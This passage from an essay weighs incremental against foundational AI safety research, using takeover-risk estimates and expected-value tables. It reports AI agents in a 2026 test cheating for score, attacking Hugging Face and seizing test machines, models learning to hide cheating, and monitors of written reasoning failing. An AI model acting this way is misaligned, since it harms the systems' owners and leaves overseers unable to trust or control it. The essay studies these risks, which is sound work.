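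Of the technologies with good records, Android is probably the closest match to AI safety, because attackers look for whatever weaknesses remain. A breakthrough, the switch to Rust, probably accounts for most of its improvement, but one case can't establish a base rate. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that no reference class can establish whether the chance of an AI takeover is 10% or 50%. Reference classes probably can't establish the chance that incremental safety research succeeds, either.

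### Will the present paradigm last until handover?

Wentworth considers it extremely obvious that a new paradigm will make much of today's safety research obsolete before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Greenblatt thinks this may happen only after AI systems can replace people at all intellectual work, in which case those systems could deal with it. He estimates that applying present methods thoughtfully and laboriously, with a lot of experimentation, could reduce the risk from handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, though he could imagine being persuaded of a considerably lower figure. A 25% chance of disaster still gives even people who accept his estimate good reason to look for better methods.

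Wentworth's main objection is that handing the problem to early AI systems would likely produce "slop", research that looks fine on a quick review but is wrong. People could recognise which AI-written research would still hold in a new paradigm only if they already understood a lot about how methods carry over.

Greenblatt replied that people could decide whether to trust an AI system by examining its judgement in other areas instead of the safety research itself. He asked whether handing the work to aliens, or to another group of humans, would also require a full solution first. Wentworth answered that the aliens would kill us and that with humans it would depend on the details. In his view, a safe handover requires people to tell good research from slop and to make sure that each generation of AI builds trustworthy successors. He argued that people who could do both would already have solved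 the core of the problem.

People may have to make this decision before they feel ready. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that refusing to defer to AI systems becomes less competitive as the systems improve, and that controlling sufficiently capable ones becomes infeasible. They also describe partial handovers, in which people defer on some tasks and keep control of others. One contributor to the discussion of *Types of handoff to AIs* thinks it could plausibly be right to hand over control despite a serious chance that the systems are scheming, if the alternatives are worse.

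How much damage slop would do depends on the kind of research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three:

- Some research improves a number, such as a model's score for honesty.
- Some is like normal science, in which people can test an idea with further experiments.
- Conceptual research, such as a theory of what makes an AI system trustworthy, has to be judged by thinking and arguing.

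People have been good at evaluating normal science but fairly weak at evaluating conceptual research. Christiano responds to the worry about checking by arguing that, in almost every area of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. That seems right for experiments but less convincing for conceptual research, where a new paradigm would probably start.

Carlsmith's answer is to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways to check the rest. For instance, automated researchers could run many experiments on whether people judge arguments better after hearing two AI systems debate them. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the top human safety researchers without needing major conceptual advances that can't be tested. If he is right, present methods need to keep working only until those systems exist, which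 is much easier than working until superintelligence.

It also matters how long language models remain the leading kind of AI. One LessWrong commenter gave them about a 65% chance of being the key paradigm behind fully automated AI research, assuming that AI of human-level generality arrives before 2035. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better, and that if progress did stall, there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried out ideas they already have. Safety researchers would then have only months to adapt their methods.

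Others expect a bigger change. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher interviewed by Shapira in *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, thinks a more brain-like kind of AI will be much less friendly than today's models. Greenblatt has suggested that developers could stick with deep learning so that current safety tools still applied, even if another approach were more competitive. Wentworth accepted that someone could try this, but thought it very unlikely to happen and wasn't sure it would work.

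The 65% is probably too high for safety methods, because they can fail even if the kind of AI stays the same. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning stops working if the model no longer writes it down.

### The first critical attempt

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI safety can't progress as other engineering does. Engineers usually build something, watch it fail and fix it. With AI, people can do this only while the systems are too weak to take over. The methods then have to work on a system that could take over, and if they fail, nobody gets to try again.

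Yudkowsky made the same argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), using an example from neural networks. Each unit in a network passes its input through a simple function. For decades, most researchers used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Its slope is never more than 1/4, so passing a training signal back through ten layers of sigmoids can shrink it to about a millionth. The ReLU, max(*x*, 0), has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and works much better, but researchers took decades to discover, test and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects people to make the first critical attempt with safety methods equivalent to sigmoids.

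Changing the function in each unit is a very successful incremental step, but this example mainly shows that even a simple improvement can take decades to find. The best small steps in AI safety may therefore arrive too late.

In his 2022 reply, Christiano agrees that people have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but says they can still learn from experiments and failures beforehand. For example, they can study deception in models too weak to do much harm. He thinks the first-attempt problem makes the science only somewhat harder but the institutional problem vastly harder. Airlines can't ignore a crash, but AI companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it's too late.

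Christiano also has an older reason to expect useful warnings. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will usually make the worse version first. For AI, this means systems almost as capable as the most dangerous ones should arrive earlier and change the world a great deal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the world economy now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one.

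The surveys of past technologies give this argument moderate support, because most trends had no large, clear jump. But they don't guarantee that the weaker version will come long enough before the stronger one. In 2022 Christiano himself thought that AI would probably go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable within years, and possibly within months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there is more time. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to remain in control, and recommend making society resilient to accidents and misuse. If they are right, there may never be a single critical attempt, and small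 improvements are a natural way to make AI safer.

AI has become more capable very quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's figures for a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems completed around 40% of the jobs acceptably by November 2026, up from less than 2% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that passing a test is different from changing the economy. But a company can use a new model in its own research straight away, without waiting for other organisations to adopt it, and Christiano is most worried about this part of the economy.

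An incident in 2026 gave some support to Christiano's argument that weaker versions come first. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security cheated to get a better score, attacked the platform Hugging Face and took over the computers running the test. Christiano says a takeover attempt would look almost the same, except that these agents didn't see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. People can learn from a survivable failure like this, but he calls the available fixes "promising but partial". When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

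Christiano now thinks there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the odds would be roughly even if people developed AI as fast as they could. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a higher figure from November, closer to 10% than 1% for the next year. Christiano calls such numbers subjective opinions. Infobae reports a remark by the news site Gizmodo that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to treat that as the whole explanation.

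His warning is compatible with what he wrote in 2018. Weaker versions can still come first when progress is very fast, but people have less time to learn from them.

### The four conditions and the deadline

AI safety only partly meets the four conditions under which small steps have been enough elsewhere. Its parts aren't fully separable, since a fix for one kind of misbehaviour can make a model worse at following instructions. Researchers have a fairly good measure of resistance to jailbreaks, but not of ordinary behaviour, because models can recognise tests. People have survived every failure so far, but that could change once a system can take over.

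It is hard to judge how far present methods are from their limit, and some signs are worrying. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026) reports that Christiano expects reinforcement learning from human feedback to break down at some point. Penalising cheating may also have a problem like the one Watt found in Newcomen's cylinder. Developers can penalise only the cheating they detect, so the penalty can teach a model either to be honest or to hide its cheating better. If different versions of the penalty keep failing for this reason, researchers probably need another approach. But not every version has failed, since some of the newest models cheat much less than others.

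Most past technologies had no deadline. Nobody needed the Cornish engine to reach a particular duty by 1830. But Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He sees no evidence that progress will slow by itself in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

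The LessWrong post that compared person-years assumed more time, perhaps 5 to 20 years, but still found the pace too slow. The field grows by about 20% a year, so in five years the total work done will be about 2.5 times what it is now. If researchers have done 10% of what is needed so far, they will have done 25% by then. If the field started growing by 50% a year, they would reach about 40%. AI agents may speed this up a lot, though the post cautions against relying on them without close supervision.

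A short deadline is usually even worse for breakthroughs, since those in oil refining and cystic fibrosis typically took more than a decade to go from discovery to use. People can also try to postpone the deadline. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. This would leave time for many more small steps, and perhaps for a breakthrough.

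### What a small contribution is worth

Suppose a small improvement to current methods is worth 1 if the present paradigm lasts long enough for people to use it. Let *p* be the chance that it lasts and *c* the part of the improvement's value that carries over if it doesn't. The expected value is then

*V* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*

At a 65% chance, an improvement that doesn't carry over at all is worth 0.65. If a quarter of it carries over, it is worth 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 0.74. The table below compares this with a 10% chance, which someone closer to Wentworth's view might choose, though he doesn't give a figure.

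| Part that carries over | Value if *p* is 65% | Value if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.91 | 0.78 |

For someone who accepts the 65% estimate, carry-over matters little, because raising it from none to half makes a small contribution only about a quarter more valuable. For someone who expects a new paradigm, the same change makes the contribution more than five times as valuable. The people most sceptical of incremental work therefore have the most to gain from choosing work that is likely to carry over.

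We can often guess which incremental work will carry over to a new paradigm. When Stockfish switched to a neural network, it kept the improvements to its search but lost those to its handwritten evaluation. In AI safety, a pattern found inside one model is unlikely to carry over. A good procedure for finding out whether a system is hiding something is more likely to, and so are practices such as reporting near misses.

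The calculation may still overstate the value of small steps. Even if language models remain the leading kind of AI, present safety methods may be inadequate for the most capable ones. If those methods had a 75% chance of working, which is one way to read Greenblatt's 25% risk, *p* would fall from 65% to about 49%. If a quarter of a small contribution's value carried over in the remaining cases, the contribution would be worth 0.62.

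### Dividing the effort

Foundational research, which looks for a new working principle, is harder to value because most of it fails. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail completely. BetaKit reports that he puts the backup's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

If a foundational project has a 10% chance of succeeding, and its success matters only if present methods fail, then with *p* at 65% the project has a 3.5% chance of mattering. To match a small contribution worth 0.74 that costs the same, a success would have to be worth about 21 times as much as a small contribution that people use. That is plausible, since the top 1% of steps were worth 22 and 53 times the average step in the two skewed distributions used earlier to model the value of inventions. But it is a lot to ask that one project in ten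 produce something that valuable.

Comparing single projects could suggest putting everyone on whichever kind of research scores higher. That would be a mistake, because the thousandth person working on a problem usually adds less than the tenth. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that each doubling of effort on one kind of research adds the same amount. If *x* is the share of effort that goes to incremental work, the total value is then

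*V* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*)

The formula weights foundational research by the chance that people will need it. It also assumes that doubling foundational effort helps as much in that case as doubling incremental effort helps if the paradigm lasts. The best share for incremental work is then

*x* = *V* / (*V* + 1 − *p*)

If nothing carries over, this is simply *p*, so someone who believes the 65% would put 65% of the effort into incremental work. The other assumptions change the split as follows:

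| Assumptions | Incremental | Foundational |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is 65%, a quarter carries over | 68% | 32% |
| *p* is 49%, a quarter carries over | 55% | 45% |
| *p* is 10%, a quarter carries over | 27% | 73% |
| *p* is 10%, nothing carries over | 10% | 90% |

Nobody should take these percentages literally, but moderate uncertainty about the paradigm probably leaves room for a lot of both kinds of work. Even a confident sceptic should probably put some effort into small steps, especially those likely to carry over.

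The deadline can change the split as much as the paradigm does. Suppose a small step has an 80% chance of being ready in time and a foundational result only 20%. Multiplying each weight by its chance raises the incremental share from 68% to 89%. If a delay raised the foundational result's chance to 60% and left the small step's at 80%, the incremental share would fall to 74%. Slowing AI development would therefore most help the research that needs the most time. A very short deadline favours small steps because they can be ready in time, even if they are unlikely to be enough.

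The best choice for the next researcher also depends on what others are already doing, so it can differ from the best split for the whole field. In 2022 Christiano thought that people gravitated to the most tractable research, and that relatively few were working effectively on the problems most relevant to catastrophe. If that is still true, the next researcher should lean further towards foundational work than the table suggests.

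AI agents strengthen this argument because they have so far been much better at refining methods against a clear score than at open-ended research. As they take over more of the small steps, people's time becomes more valuable for conceptual work and for checking what the agents produce. Some of that checking work will itself be incremental, since better tests for AI-written research are small improvements that would help under almost any paradigm.
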